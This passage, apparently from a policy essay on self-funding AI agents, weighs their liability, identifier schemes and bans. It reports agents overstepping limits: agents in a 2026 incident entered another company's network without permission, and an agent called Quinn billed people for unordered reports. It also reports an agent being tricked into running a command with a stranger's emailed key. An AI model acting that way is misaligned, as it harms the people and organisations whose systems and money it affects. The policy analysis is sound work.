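The agent's control may be weaker than it seems, too. It has to store the wallet's key somewhere, and whoever runs the server can often copy it. Qu and colleagues cite Truth Terminal as an early example of an agent with its own wallet, but Andy Ayrey controlled that wallet. A thief can also take the money by tricking the agent. One of the OpenLife agents accepted an access key from a stranger's email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent it. A bank can sometimes reverse a fraudulent transfer, while a payment in cryptocurrency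 is usually final.

### Who answers for harm

Under present law, nobody can sue an AI agent. Qu and colleagues explain that liability usually falls on the people or companies that developed, deployed or operated it. In 2025, for example, a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability case over a teenager's suicide to proceed against the developers of a chatbot, but did not decide whether they were liable.

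This arrangement works reasonably well when an agent has an obvious operator. If someone Quinn billed had paid for a report they never ordered, they could have complained to Bottleneck Labs. The arrangement is harder to apply if an agent has been running for years, has rewritten much of its own code and has no known owner. Being hard to find doesn't free the person who released it from responsibility, but a court would need evidence connecting the harm to something they did.

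Qu and colleagues discuss giving such agents a limited legal personality, somewhat like a company's. A court could then fine an agent or freeze its money, and the law could require it to carry insurance. Their reasons are practical, and they don't suggest that agents should have human rights. The danger is that developers would use their agents to avoid liability. Someone could put $100 in an agent's wallet, let it cause $100,000 of damage and tell the victims to sue the agent. Qu and colleagues would therefore keep some liability for anyone who plays a material part in deploying an agent or benefits from it, especially if required safeguards are missing.

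Where the money goes could help identify those people. A developer might let an agent keep everything it earns, share a wallet with it, or take a cut of any surplus. Qu and colleagues expect the versions that pay the developer to appear first. If so, the first self-funding agents may be easier for courts to deal with than later ones, because the payments would be traceable to the developer.

### Ball's case for identifying agents

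Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that self-sovereign agents are inevitable and that identifying them would be better than banning them. He thinks many of the abilities that make agents useful to businesses would also let them run independently, and that no rule or safety method will reach every developer. Some people have told him they intend to release such agents, as performance art or because they don't believe software can be dangerous. He notes that the agents that got into another company's network without permission in the 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face incident did not try to secure their own survival.

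Ball takes the four properties from Qu and colleagues but changes the first. He describes operational independence as an AI system's ability to decide what it wants to do, whereas they mean only that it can carry out tasks without supervision. He also thinks today's best systems may already have all four. That is hard to reconcile with the business trials and OpenLife, in which no agent clearly covered its full costs.

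Ball's argument against a ban is mainly economic. Language models are expensive to run compared with most software, so every independent agent needs an income. He expects agents to compete for online odd jobs until the pay barely covers their computing costs, while some kinds of crime will pay better. If a ban shuts agents out of legal work, he argues, more of them will turn to crime. He compares this to the War on Drugs, which he thinks worsened many of the drug trade's problems.

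Ball instead proposes giving every agent a permanent identifier, like a US Social Security number. An agent that works for someone would be traceable to that person. An agent with no owner would have its own number and could trade legally. If it committed crimes, a blacklist would shut it out of the legal economy and it would lose access to its money. Ownerless agents would also face limits on activities such as buying houses or operating bulldozers. People would need identifiers too, although Ball wants to protect anonymous speech. He admits that nobody is close to building such a system and that he doesn't know who should. He thinks a US government-led effort would probably fail, and that a new company or non-profit might do better with government as a partner.

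It is also unclear what the number should identify. If it identifies a single agent, the developer could restart a blacklisted agent under a new number. Ball also considers tying numbers to the underlying model, so that crimes by some agents could exclude every ownerless agent that uses the same model. He thinks this would give AI systems that help build new models a reason to make those models behave well. That assumes the systems care whether later models can trade, and there is little evidence that current models pursue such distant outcomes.

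One reader of the essay commented that an identifier shows who is accountable for a decision but not whether the decision was right. If Quinn had had an identifier, the people it billed would have known whom to complain to, but they would still have received the invoices.

### The case for a ban

Another reader was angry that people involved in building dangerous technology keep calling the result inevitable. Even if Ball is right that some self-sovereign agents will appear, a ban could still be useful, because the number of agents matters too. Ball thinks there could be very few or enormously many, depending on how profitable they are. Qu and colleagues concede that control by governments and cloud companies would affect how common such agents are, though not whether they exist.

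A ban could reduce the number of self-funding agents without catching every one. An agent that earns $20 a day and costs $15 a day to run can keep running. If a ban forces it to pay someone another $6 a day to rent a server in their name, it loses money and eventually stops.

The comparison with drugs is also weakest here. A person who can't find legal work still has to eat, and may turn to crime. An agent that can't earn money stops running, unless someone pays for it or it is able and willing to commit crimes. Suppose there are 100 ownerless agents, ten of them criminal. If a ban stops 80 of the honest ones and the other ten turn to crime, there will be 20 criminal agents. If the police and cloud companies can shut down 12 of those, eight will remain, fewer than before the ban. The result depends on how many agents turn to crime and how well the ban is enforced, and nobody has good evidence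 about either.

Requiring identification takes as much enforcement as a ban. Criminal agents won't register honestly, and some will use a real person's number. If websites and banks can recognise unregistered agents well enough to turn them away, they can probably enforce a ban too. Ball's best reply is that registration, unlike a ban, gives an honest agent something to lose.

A narrower ban would forbid only releasing an agent with no responsible owner. Ball might accept something like this, since he thinks people may one day regard such releases as crimes. Andon Labs could still run its shops, and the OpenLife trial could continue, because its researchers monitor the agents and can stop any of them. The ban would also simplify identification, because every legal agent's number would be traceable to a person or company.

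Qu and colleagues doubt that the threat of punishment would deter people who act out of ideology or malice, particularly when an agent is cheap to launch. They are probably right about some of those people, but launching the OpenLife agents was much easier than keeping them running, which cost $15 a day for each agent and took months of repairs. As long as agents need that much support, someone has to keep providing it, and the law can act against that person even if it can't act against the agent.
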